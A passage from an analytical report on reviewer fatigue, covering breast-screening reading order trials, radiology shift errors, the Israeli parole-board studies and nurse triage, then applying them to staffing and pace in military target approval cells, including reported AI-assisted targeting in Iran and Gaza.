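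With two readers, the order can also affect how many cancers both miss. Suppose each reader's miss rate rises evenly from 5% at the start of a batch to 15% at the end, and their misses are otherwise independent. If both read in the same order, the chance that both miss a cancer is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, at the start and 15% × 15%, or 2.25%, at the end. If they read in opposite orders, it is 5% × 15%, or 0.75%, at either end. In the middle of the batch, it is 1% in both arrangements.

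To average over the whole batch, let *x* be a case's position, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. The miss rate at that position is *p*(*x*) = 0.05 + 0.10*x*.

| Order | Share of bad cases that both readers miss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both | ∫₀¹ *p*(*x*)² d*x* | 1.08% |
| A separate random order for each | (∫₀¹ *p*(*x*) d*x*)² | 1.00% |
| Opposite | ∫₀¹ *p*(*x*) *p*(1 − *x*) d*x* | 0.92% |

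Giving both readers the same random order would not help. They would still be at their weakest on the same cases, so the average would stay at 1.08%.

If *m* is the average miss rate and *d* is the rise from start to end, the share of bad cases that both readers miss is *m*² + *d*²/12 when they read in the same order and *m*² − *d*²/12 when they read in opposite orders. The gain from opposite orders is *d*²/6, so halving the decline in performance cuts the gain to a quarter. In the example, opposite orders catch one more bad case in every 600. Adding the second reader helps far more, since one reader alone would miss 10%.

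Two readers often miss the same cancers, because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) examined cases from the trial in which neither reader knew the other's decision. Among women who had been screened before, 5,577 had a cancer that was found at that screen, at the next one or in between. Each reader had passed about half of these women. If their decisions had been independent, both readers would have passed 24% of the women, but both passed 44%.

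That figure overstates the problem because it counts cancers found up to three years later, some of which nobody could have seen on the original images. But when both readers miss a case because it is hard, moving it in the queue won't help much.

### The CO-OPS trial

The idea of reversing the order came from signs that readers' decisions changed as they worked. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) examined four years of records from seven readers at one centre. The readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

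The CO-OPS trial ran for a year at each of 46 centres and covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues reported the results in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016). When a reader opened a batch, the software randomly chose one of four arrangements: both readers went forward, both went backward, only the first went backward, or only the second went backward. Because some pairs in the control group also read backward, a reader going backward could not tell which group the batch was in.

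| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers found | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The order also did not matter for the first and last five cases in a batch, where it should have mattered most, or for batches that both readers examined later in the day. The result was the same at centres that hid the first reader's decision. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as planned, often because a reader changed the order, but that is too few to hide a large effect.

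The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer found per 2,000 women, an estimate they based on three years of records from eight centres. The trial's 95% confidence interval runs from one fewer per 5,000 women to one more per 2,500, so a gain of that size is unlikely.

The trial could easily have missed a much smaller gain. Suppose 10 women in every 1,000 have a cancer that a reader could find. Catching one more cancer in every 600, as in the worked example, would then mean one more for every 60,000 women screened. By the same formula, a gain of one per 2,000 women would require each reader's miss rate to rise by about 55 percentage points over a batch, which is implausible for trained specialists. The trial is therefore good evidence that reversing the order has little benefit in English breast screening, but weak evidence on whether readers get worse during a batch.

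Within a batch, the chance of finding a cancer was about the same at the 40th case as at the first, but the share of women the first reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

Readers recalled more women early in a batch than later, but reading in opposite orders did not lead to more disagreements. It should have if both readers' extra early recalls had involved the same women. The researchers suggest that readers differ in what they find suspicious, so their extra recalls involve different women. Quinn and colleagues found something similar when they compared readers who recalled unusually many women.

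The batches may also have been too short to show a decline. Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes to read, and in laboratory experiments the vigilance decrement is usually complete after 25 to 35 minutes.

### Two hundred cases without a break

In their 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues dealt with this problem by joining batches together. They counted a break only when a reader made no decision for 20 minutes, and they tracked performance over up to 200 consecutive cases, or two hours of reading at the median of 36 seconds a case. The analysis covered 1,069,566 women and the decisions of 360 experts. It also included cancers that caused symptoms within three years of a woman being cleared, which the trial's first report could not include.

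| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The readers became faster and recalled fewer women, with no statistically significant fall in the cancers they found. The drop matters to the women because most of those recalled do not have cancer. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates amounts to 28,400 recalls.

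The study did not detect a decline in the odds of finding a cancer as sessions went on, but it did not rule out a moderate one over very long sessions. The team estimated that each additional five cases multiplied the odds by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over a session of 200 cases, which has 40 steps of five, the estimate implies that the odds fall by about 8%, and the interval runs from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

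Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the results to a shift in criterion. They draw on a model of visual search with two thresholds, one for how much evidence the reader demands and one for how long the reader searches before giving up. In their account, as a session goes on, the reader demands more evidence and stops searching sooner, but remains about as good at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

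A reader who starts out very cautious can become stricter about recalling women without missing many more cancers. English readers begin a session by recalling some women whose mammograms show only slight signs, few of whom have cancer. These are the first women they stop recalling as they become stricter. A reader who started with a stricter criterion would recall fewer such women, and so would miss more cancers by becoming stricter still.

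Breaks partly reversed the change. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a session after at least eight hours without reading, and 4.7% when the analysis included breaks as short as 20 minutes. The extra caution after a break is mostly a drawback in breast screening, but it might be a reason to give breaks to people who approve air strikes.

### Could something else explain the pattern?

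The researchers checked three other explanations for the fall in recalls and reading time.

Recalls and reading times fell as readers worked through a batch, whichever end they started from. If the pattern had come from differences between women early and late in the batch, it should have reversed for readers who worked backward.

Readers who worked long sessions might have been quicker and recalled fewer women anyway. Only those readers would still be working at the 150th case, which would make it look as if everyone had changed. To test this, the team repeated the analysis using only sessions above a given length, so that the same sessions contributed to the early and late results. The fall remained.

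Readers might also have put off difficult cases. The software recorded any case they put off, and the researchers left those cases out. Including them did not change the conclusions.

These checks make it likely that the time spent reading caused the change, rather than the mix of cases or readers. But as in the airport trial, people chose when to stop, so the results do not show how well they would have done if a manager had required them to continue.

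Taylor-Phillips and colleagues advise against limits on continuous viewing in breast screening. They recommend letting readers examine up to 200 women's mammograms in a row if they wish, with breaks when they choose and as few interruptions as possible. In 2016 the trial team had recommended batches of only up to 60. The newer advice is reasonable for readers who are free to stop. A screening centre that made 200 cases a quota would be relying on evidence from sessions in which readers had that freedom.

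### A small fall in Norway

European guidelines from 2006, based mainly on expert opinion, suggested that readers perform worse after 30 to 40 minutes. At 20 to 30 seconds a case, that implies a cap of at most about 120 cases per batch. To find better evidence, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed nearly three million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's national screening programme. The readings covered 610,104 women screened between 2012 and 2018.

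In Norway, too, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. The researchers treated a pause of at least 15 minutes as the end of a batch. They estimated how performance changed with a case's position in the batch, adjusting for the time of day, the day of the week and differences between radiologists.

| Position in the batch | Cancers flagged per 1,000 readings | Share of known cancers flagged | False alarms | Median time per case |
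|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 4.0 | 88.6% | 5.4% | 35 seconds |
| 60th | 3.9 | 87.7% | 4.9% | 27 seconds |
| 150th | 3.7 | 85.9% | 4.3% | 23 seconds |

As in England, the readers sped up and raised fewer false alarms. But they also flagged slightly fewer cancers, a statistically significant drop. Backmann and colleagues suggested that batches of about 60 to 70 might be suitable.

The Norwegian records have two weaknesses. The researchers counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so their count leaves out cancers that both missed. Cancers were also more common early in a batch. Radiologists flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions, almost twice the rate after the 66th. The researchers think that staff sometimes alerted radiologists to suspicious images, and that the radiologists read those first.

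The team left the first three positions out of its estimates, but if some suspicious cases were read fourth or tenth, the later decline would look steeper than it was. Reading the suspicious cases first could also cause a real decline, because it makes cancers rarer in the rest of the batch, and rare targets are easier to miss, as with threats in baggage.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference between the two countries. If Norwegian readers start from a different criterion, the same shift in criterion could make them miss more cancers. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is difficult because the two programmes screen different populations at different intervals.

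The Norwegian and English results may differ little. Over the first 100 cases, the number of cancers flagged fell by about 5% in Norway, and the English estimate implies a fall of about 4%. The Norwegian study had nearly three times as many readings to analyse, which made it easier to distinguish a small decline from chance. Together, the studies suggest that mammogram readers may find slightly fewer cancers as a long session goes on, while raising considerably fewer false alarms.

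Whether that justifies a batch cap depends on how a programme weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm. A cap would also mean more breaks, and readers in England recalled more women after each break.

### Long shifts and heavy caseloads

Other branches of radiology provide stronger evidence for limits. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, by Hanna and colleagues, analysed 2.9 million examinations that radiologists at an American company read remotely in 2015. Reviewers found 4,294 major errors. More of them came late in shifts than early, and they peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours.

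Shifts with a major error were also busier, averaging 119 examinations compared with 68 for all shifts. This is about what one would expect even if caseload had no effect on the risk per examination, because a busy shift offers more chances to make a mistake. If every examination carried the same small risk, the average volume of shifts with errors would be about *m* + *s*²/*m*, where *m* is the average volume of all shifts and *s* is the standard deviation. With the company's figures of 67.6 and 60.2, that comes to 121, close to the observed 119.

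*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by calculating errors per 1,000 scans. It uses seven years of records on CT and MRI scans, mostly of the brain and spine, from one American hospital. The known error rate was 1.34 per 1,000 on shifts of up to 19 scans and 3.03 per 1,000 on shifts of 67 to 90. The paper recommends a cap of 19 to 26 scans a shift.

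The link between volume and errors is plausible, but the exact cap is doubtful. The team searched its own data for the cutoffs that best separated safer shifts from riskier ones, which tends to exaggerate the difference. It also didn't account for shift length, which ranged from 6 to 12 hours. Someone reading 40 scans has, on average, twice as long for each in a 12-hour shift as in a 6-hour one.

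Some professional bodies recommend hourly limits instead. According to Ivanovic and colleagues, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended in 2012 that radiologists read no more than six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or two if they are complex. Japan's equivalent recommended a limit of four in 2022. A cap of 26 in a nine-hour shift would average fewer than three an hour.

Smaller studies have followed the same radiologists as they became tired. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for broken bones before and after a day's work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In another experiment, 12 radiologists did considerably worse after a night shift than during the day. Trainees who worked more than ten hours had a major error rate of 2% in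 the last two hours, compared with 1% before that.

These findings are compatible with the breast screening results because the English analysis followed people for about two hours after a break, whereas the radiologists' errors peaked after ten hours on duty. Someone could reasonably read 200 mammograms in a row at 10 a.m. and still be unfit to read 20 at the end of a 12-hour night shift.

A mammogram reader examines four images for each woman and makes one decision, while a CT scan can contain hundreds of images and several unrelated problems. A radiologist on call may also have urgent cases arriving all the time and little choice about when to rest.

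Rest and a lighter load may reduce the risk at night. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital that limits emergency radiologists to 12 consecutive hours, with 24 hours off before a night shift and 48 after it. Senior staff corrected reports no more often at night than by day. But radiologists there also had fewer reports to write at night, about 20 an hour instead of 26, so the effect of rest is hard to separate from that of the lighter load.

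Working at night seems to raise error rates more for demanding scans. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review, cites major error rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for ordinary X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. This difference is a reason to test a limit from one kind of review before applying it to another.

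### Longer scans and AI-assisted reading

A batch length that works for mammograms may be too long for other breast screening images. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* studied readers who were learning to interpret a shortened form of breast MRI. Their overall accuracy tended to worsen when they read more than 50 scans in a batch. The researchers suggested that MRI might tire readers sooner because each scan has more images to review. Experienced readers might manage longer batches.

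*Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article, discusses proposals for AI to take over normal screening examinations. This would save a lot of time, since nearly all the women screened are healthy. But the article argues that reading many normal images in a batch helps radiologists recalibrate and remember what healthy anatomy looks like.

Taylor-Phillips and Stinton expected such sorting to have two opposing effects. The remaining cases would be harder, which could tire readers sooner, but a larger share would contain cancer, which should make readers less likely to miss one. If 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer and the software correctly clears half of the healthy ones, readers see 505 cases instead of 1,000, and the share with cancer rises from 1% to almost 2%.

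The caseload has nearly halved, but reading time may have fallen by less, because the software has removed the cases that readers could clear fastest. A batch of 40 would now take longer and contain more difficult decisions. Most cases in the English and Norwegian batches were easy, so those results cannot show how many of these harder cases someone can read before needing a break.

Taylor-Phillips and Stinton warned that software that marks suspicious areas on the image could interrupt readers with false prompts and lead to more false alarms, as earlier computer aids had done in breast screening. If readers become less ready to recall women partly because they settle into a rhythm, frequent prompts might prevent that.

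## Parole judges and clinicians: whether breaks change decisions

Mammogram readers look for cancer, and later tests usually show whether they were right. People who approve targets look for errors too, but much of their work is judging matters such as whether the expected harm to civilians is too great, and often nobody can check afterwards whether they judged correctly. The best-known evidence that breaks affect judgements like these comes from parole hearings in Israel.

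### The parole study

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges presided over two boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests, and a criminologist and a social worker advised them. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and others wanted a change in their conditions, such as a move to another prison. Each judge decided about 23 cases a day, at six minutes each, and took two meal breaks.

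At the start of each session, judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time. This fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the meal break. All eight judges ruled for prisoners more often early in a session than late. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for the crime, the time served, previous prison terms and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan.

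The researchers suggested that judges tire of making decisions and fall back on the easier answer, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. Refusals did seem easier, taking 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written decisions were about half as long. The number of cases a judge had decided predicted the rulings better than elapsed time did, which would be a reason to cap cases per session rather than hours. But the two rose together so closely that their effects were very hard to separate. The judges also ate at every break, so the study could not distinguish the effect of food from that of rest.

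The fall to nearly zero overstates the drop that most prisoners faced. Few sessions ran long enough to reach the last positions on the published graph, so those points represent only a handful of cases. According to the study's supplement, the drop is about 45 percentage points when the analysis includes 80% of each session's cases instead of 95%.

The board members had not noticed the pattern. When the researchers described three possible patterns to 16 board members, 15 chose the one in which order made no difference, and none chose the one found in the data. If the effect is real, a target approval cell can't count on its reviewers to report it.

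### Prisoners without lawyers

Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011) quotes an early sceptic, Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell. He thought the result was too neat and suspected that the judges had somehow arranged the order of their cases without the researchers realising.

Later that year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and prison and court staff, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session. In their data, 35% of prisoners with a lawyer succeeded, compared with 15% of those without one. Refusals would therefore be more common late in a session even if judges never tired.

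Differences in legal representation can't explain the whole pattern, though. Even if every prisoner at the start had a lawyer and none at the end did, the fall would be only 20 percentage points on these figures.

Danziger and his co-authors replied that the decline persisted when they took lawyers into account. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline stayed the same size.

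### A judge who plans for lunch

Glöckner showed that a judge could produce much of the pattern just by managing time sensibly. He simulated a judge who never tires and hears cases in random order, with 36% of them deserving a favourable ruling. Favourable rulings take longer, as they did in the real data. The judge works for about an hour, but leaves any case that looks too long to finish before the break and hears it first in the next session.

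Suppose five minutes remain. In one version of the simulation, 12% of the favourable cases would fit into that time, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Among the cases the judge could still take, the share that deserve a favourable ruling is

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

The rate of favourable rulings falls from 36% to 13%, although the judge's standards have not changed. The judge then hears the postponed long cases at the start of the next session, which raises the rate and makes it look as if the meal had helped.

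The simulation's sessions begin at about 45% favourable rulings, not the 65% in the original data. It also assumes that judges guess how long the next case will take, whereas Danziger and colleagues maintain that judges knew no details of a case before it began. When Glöckner removed the guess, the decline in favourable rulings disappeared. A smaller decline, of roughly 15 points, returned when he made successive rulings slightly alike and dropped the last 5% of each session's cases, as the original researchers had done for their graph. He estimated that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, so lawyers, fatigue or both may also have had some effect.

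The Nautilus essay *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that psychologists should dismiss the finding altogether because no psychological mechanism could produce so large an effect. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects to legal scholars citing hungry judges as a reason to bring AI into the courts. The same objection would apply to anyone who used the story to argue for leaving more of the targeting decision to software.

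The parole researchers drew on ego depletion, the theory that self-control and decision-making use up a limited mental resource. Glöckner reports that when 23 laboratories tested the theory together on 2,142 people, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero.

### A second set of parole rulings

Two of the original researchers have since studied the same parole system again, using new data. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. Again, the share of prisoners granted parole fell as the number of cases since the last break rose, but only from about 60% to about 30%.

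They confirmed that prisoners with lawyers tended to come earlier. Lawyers were 17 percentage points more common in the first three cases of a session than in later ones, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference of about three points in the parole rate between early and later cases, so lawyers explain little of the decline in these data. After adjusting for lawyers and the contents of the case file, each later position still lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 points, or 14 points over ten cases.

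The team also tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges were saving long cases for after the break, early cases should have taken longer than late ones, but they did not. Leaving out the last three cases of each session reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

This is better evidence than the original study, but one of the paper's other results is a reason for doubt. The paper mainly set out to measure whether parole affects reoffending, and it found that prisoners who appeared later were more likely to return to prison. The researchers attribute this to those prisoners' lower chance of getting parole. Their estimate implies that early release lowers a prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points, although only 42% of the prisoners in the sample returned. The margin of error is wide, and the prisoners whose release depended on case order may have been unusual. But the same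 result would appear if riskier prisoners tended to come later, and then the judges would have had good reason to refuse them more often. Meier and colleagues calculate that unrecorded differences between prisoners would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to account for the effect of case order.

Outsiders can't easily settle the question because a confidentiality agreement prevents the team from sharing the data. Other judges may not behave the same way. In a study by Plonsky and others, which Meier and colleagues mention, asylum judges decided up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants.

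### Prescriptions late in the day

Doctors' decisions also change over the course of a shift. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites a study by Linder and colleagues in which doctors prescribed antibiotics more often as a shift went on, and one by Philpot and colleagues in which opioid prescriptions for low-back pain rose by the end of the day. At an orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the patients they saw first in a half-day shift and about 20% of those they saw last.

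Researchers have attributed all of these findings to decision fatigue, even though the doctors did more in some cases and less in others. They treat prescribing as the easy option because it ends the appointment quickly. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, class prescribing antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (sedatives) as less effortful than not prescribing them. In surgery, the easy option is supposedly not to operate. A theory that can explain a drift in either direction is hard to refute, and a target approval cell could not use it to predict whether tired reviewers will approve more nominations or fewer.

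Patients also choose or are given appointment times for reasons that may affect their treatment. Someone who comes at 5 p.m. because their pain got worse during the day may need a different prescription from someone who booked a 9 a.m. check-up a month ago.

Most of these studies measure whether decisions changed, not whether they got worse. Accuracy is easier to judge in financial forecasts. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that analysts were less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb on days when they issued many forecasts. This is closer to what a cell needs to know, although companies may also be harder to predict on those days.

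### Nurses on overlapping shifts

The strongest test so far comes from Sweden's telephone medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data, and a journal accepted the plan in advance. This kept them from searching the data for a pattern and calling it fatigue afterwards.

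The records covered 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses, but the main tests used only a small part of them. The first test used 9,648 calls from the afternoon hours when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average, while the afternoon shift had just begun. Calls reached both groups in an essentially random order, so both dealt with the same mix of patients. The second test compared calls taken during busy spells, just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes.

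The team predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, to be safe, and would more often give their usual rating for that kind of complaint.

| Comparison | Change in urgency when tired, on a five-level scale | Odds of giving the usual rating when tired |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift vs start of afternoon shift | +0.07 (0.00 to 0.15) | 1.07 times (0.94 to 1.20) |
| Before a break vs after it | −0.06 (−0.15 to 0.03) | 0.91 times (0.77 to 1.06) |

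The figures in brackets are 95% intervals. The differences are tiny, and around breaks they are the opposite of what was predicted. The team designed the study to detect an effect half the size of the one at the orthopaedic clinic, and the results make even an effect of that size unlikely.

The researchers drew a stronger conclusion. They calculated that all four results were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. But that ratio depends on how large an effect one expects. Their model allowed for differences of ten points or more on a scale with only five levels, so the calculation would tend to treat a small effect as none. If the expected difference is around 0.2 points, the urgency result from the overlapping shifts is about twice as likely with an effect as without one, which is hardly evidence either way. The intervals in the table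 are a better guide, and they rule out a large effect but not a slight one.

The study also found that nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this rise probably came from differences in who calls at night and which clinics are open. Someone could easily attribute it to decision fatigue instead, since an earlier study of telephone assessment had found that urgency ratings rose with the time since the last break.

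The nurses' work differs from target approval in important ways. Software guides them through each patient's symptoms, which may keep their ratings steady when they are tired. They handled about 21 calls in a typical shift, with at least one short break as well as lunch. The researchers also had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, and the nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork. The researchers did not check whether the ratings were right. A tired nurse could give the same average rating as a rested one while making more mistakes, some too high and some too low.

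### Testing for fatigue in a target approval cell

If a cell's staff put the best-documented nominations at the top of the list, approvals will fall during the shift whether or not anyone is tired. To learn from its own records whether fatigue affects approvals, the cell would need to rule out this explanation by randomizing the order, at least among nominations of similar urgency.

Random order isn't enough, because Glöckner's simulated judge also received cases in random order. The cell would have to set its breaks in advance, after a fixed time or number of cases, and have reviewers finish any open file before stopping. Otherwise they could leave the long files until after lunch. The cell could also copy the Swedish comparison by overlapping two shifts and dividing incoming nominations at random between reviewers ending their shift and those starting theirs.

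A target-approval cell would need many nominations to tell whether fatigue changes its decisions. Suppose fresh reviewers approve 80% of nominations and tired ones 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would have to review about 290 nominations. If tired reviewers approved 78% instead, each group would have to review about 6,500. A difference in approval rates would still not show which group was right, so the cell would also need test cases with known errors.

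The parole result can't replace such a test. The judges chose when to take breaks, researchers dispute whether the order of cases was random, and the result gives no reason to expect that a rest would make someone better at judging air strikes. Research on sleep loss and long shifts provides stronger grounds for limiting reviewers' hours.

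## Target approval cells: pace, staffing and present checks

A target approval cell works partway through the longer process that armed forces call targeting. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) describe this process in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. The process usually has about six phases. Political leaders and senior commanders set the aims. Staff look for and rank targets, then work out which weapon or other means would have the desired effect on each. A commander decides what to attack and assigns forces, crews plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. If the attack failed, the target may go back on the list.

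### Who checks a nomination

American joint doctrine separates vetting from validation. In vetting, intelligence staff assess whether the information behind a target nomination is accurate. In validation, staff establish whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may use their weapons.

Targeting staff also estimate how many civilians the attack might harm and look for ways to reduce that number, such as using a smaller weapon or attacking at a different time of day. A military lawyer advises the commander, who can approve the attack only if they have the authority to accept the remaining risk to civilians.

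How senior that commander must be depends on the target. In Britain, according to Tollast and colleagues, the Targeting and Effects Directive defines which people and things forces may target and who may make each decision. Separate lists name the places that forces may attack only under restrictions or may not attack at all. Commanders can delegate many approvals, but ministers and senior officials keep the most sensitive ones.

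A single nomination can need several rounds of work. Suppose analysts pick up a satellite signal of a kind that some Russian headquarters use. It could be a decoy, so they ask for a drone to look at the site, and they may have to wait because other units want the same drone. If the images confirm a headquarters, it goes on a coordinating board's priority list. If civilians live nearby, staff may propose jamming its communications instead of bombing it. Tollast and colleagues expect steps like these to limit how much software can speed up targeting, because people have to do more than decide whether to strike.

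### Prepared targets and targets that appear

In deliberate targeting, staff identify and locate the target while planning the operation, often days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that emerge during operations or less than 24 hours before the attack. Some targets of both kinds are time-sensitive, meaning forces can reach them only for a short period, so commanders give them priority or accept more risk.

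A caseload cap suits prepared targets better than mobile ones. A reviewer who reaches the cap can leave a prepared target's file until the next day, as a cytotechnologist can leave a slide, but a mobile missile launcher may have moved by then.

The information behind approvals prepared in advance gets old. Israel builds up a "bank" of targets before a war and tracks thousands of them in databases. An analyst may examine a building carefully in January, but that doesn't show who is using it in March. Someone has to look again shortly before the attack, when the cell is likely to be at its busiest.

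Emerging targets may also become a larger part of the cells' work. According to Tollast and colleagues, the Digital Targeting Web, a British programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons, is meant to multiply the number of strikes on such targets.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes and ranks targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the first day's total as ten times what American forces could process before Maven. It also quotes a sworn declaration in which the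 Pentagon's chief AI officer credited the system with helping to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

Some officers expect higher rates in a European war. In Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026), Colonel Jeffrey Pickler called that number "beyond the human scope" and said the answer was AI and automation. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day.

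| Rate | What it counts | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 900 in 12 hours | Reported US strikes at the start of the Iran war | 48 seconds |
| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck on the first day | 86 seconds |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets hit with Maven's help | 2.9 minutes |
| Over 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in the main campaign | 4.2 minutes |
| 1,500 a day | Targets that Pickler expected to process in Europe | 58 seconds |
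| 3,000 a day | Targets that a European general hoped to identify | 29 seconds |

The intervals are averages for a whole force. They don't show how long a reviewer spent on each case, because many people may have worked in parallel. Tollast and colleagues attribute the scale of the opening attack to decades of accumulated data, so reviewers may have approved many of the first day's targets long before the war, at a much slower pace. Later in the campaign, as forces worked through the prepared list, a growing share of the roughly 340 targets a day was probably new. If so, reviewers may have been under more pressure in the third week than the first day's figure suggests.

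Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the US command responsible for the Middle East, has said that AI cut processes that took hours or days down to seconds. Some of that time was saved outside human review. According to the Washington Institute, for example, intelligence about threats now reaches aircraft cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, which makes crews safer without reducing the time anyone has to check a target.

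### How many people share the work

Time per case depends on staffing as much as on the number of targets. If *n* reviewers are at work at any moment and *N* nominations arrive in a day, each reviewer has 1,440*n*/*N* minutes per nomination. For 1,000 nominations, that is about 14 minutes with 10 reviewers and 58 minutes with 40. The published strike rates give a rough idea of *N* but not of *n*, so we can't tell from them whether the reviewers of Iranian targets had enough time.

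The scarcest role limits how quickly a cell can approve targets. A cell might have 40 analysts but only one commander on duty with the authority to approve. If that commander had to sign each of the 1,000 nominations separately, they would have 86 seconds for each, however long the analysts had spent on it. A force can avoid this by delegating approval to more officers or by letting a commander approve targets in groups. Group approval saves time, but the commander then relies more heavily on the earlier checks.

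Planners hope to raise the number of targets without adding staff. Tollast and colleagues report that the new systems reduce the number of targeting staff an armed force needs, because software takes over tasks such as moving data between systems. JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for the study of air power, says in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* that the alliance cannot handle hundreds of targets a day, and proposes increasing capacity more than tenfold "without requiring more human targeteers". NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters in charge of modernising the alliance's forces, wants software that can reduce 10,000 potential targets to 1,000 priorities.

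If nominations rise tenfold and the staff stays the same size, each nomination gets a tenth as much human time. That does no harm if the lost time went into copying coordinates between systems, but it matters if the time went into checking. If software narrows 10,000 nominations to 1,000, someone still has to review those 1,000.

Software could take over some of the checking too. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes militaries using AI in decisions about whom to attack and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. A reviewer who relies on the same system for the nomination and the harm estimate may take one mistake for two separate pieces of evidence. For example, if an old record lists a clinic as a barracks, the software could both propose the building and estimate that few civilians are inside.

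The accuracy of the software therefore affects how much review a nomination needs. Just Security reports that in early tests, human analysts correctly identified tanks 84% of the time and Maven 60%, with Maven's accuracy falling to 30% in snow. Those results are weak evidence of how the current version performs, since it has had years of further development. But they suggest that a time limit adequate in clear weather may be too short in snow, when the reviewer has more errors to find.

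### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known account of rushed target review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, software that marked tens of thousands of people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day. A follow-up in +972 Magazine, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, adds that officers knew the software misidentified people in about 10% of cases, and that many checked only that the target was a man.

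The Israeli military denied this account. In a statement the Guardian published the same month, it said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people forces could attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition and the military's own restrictions.

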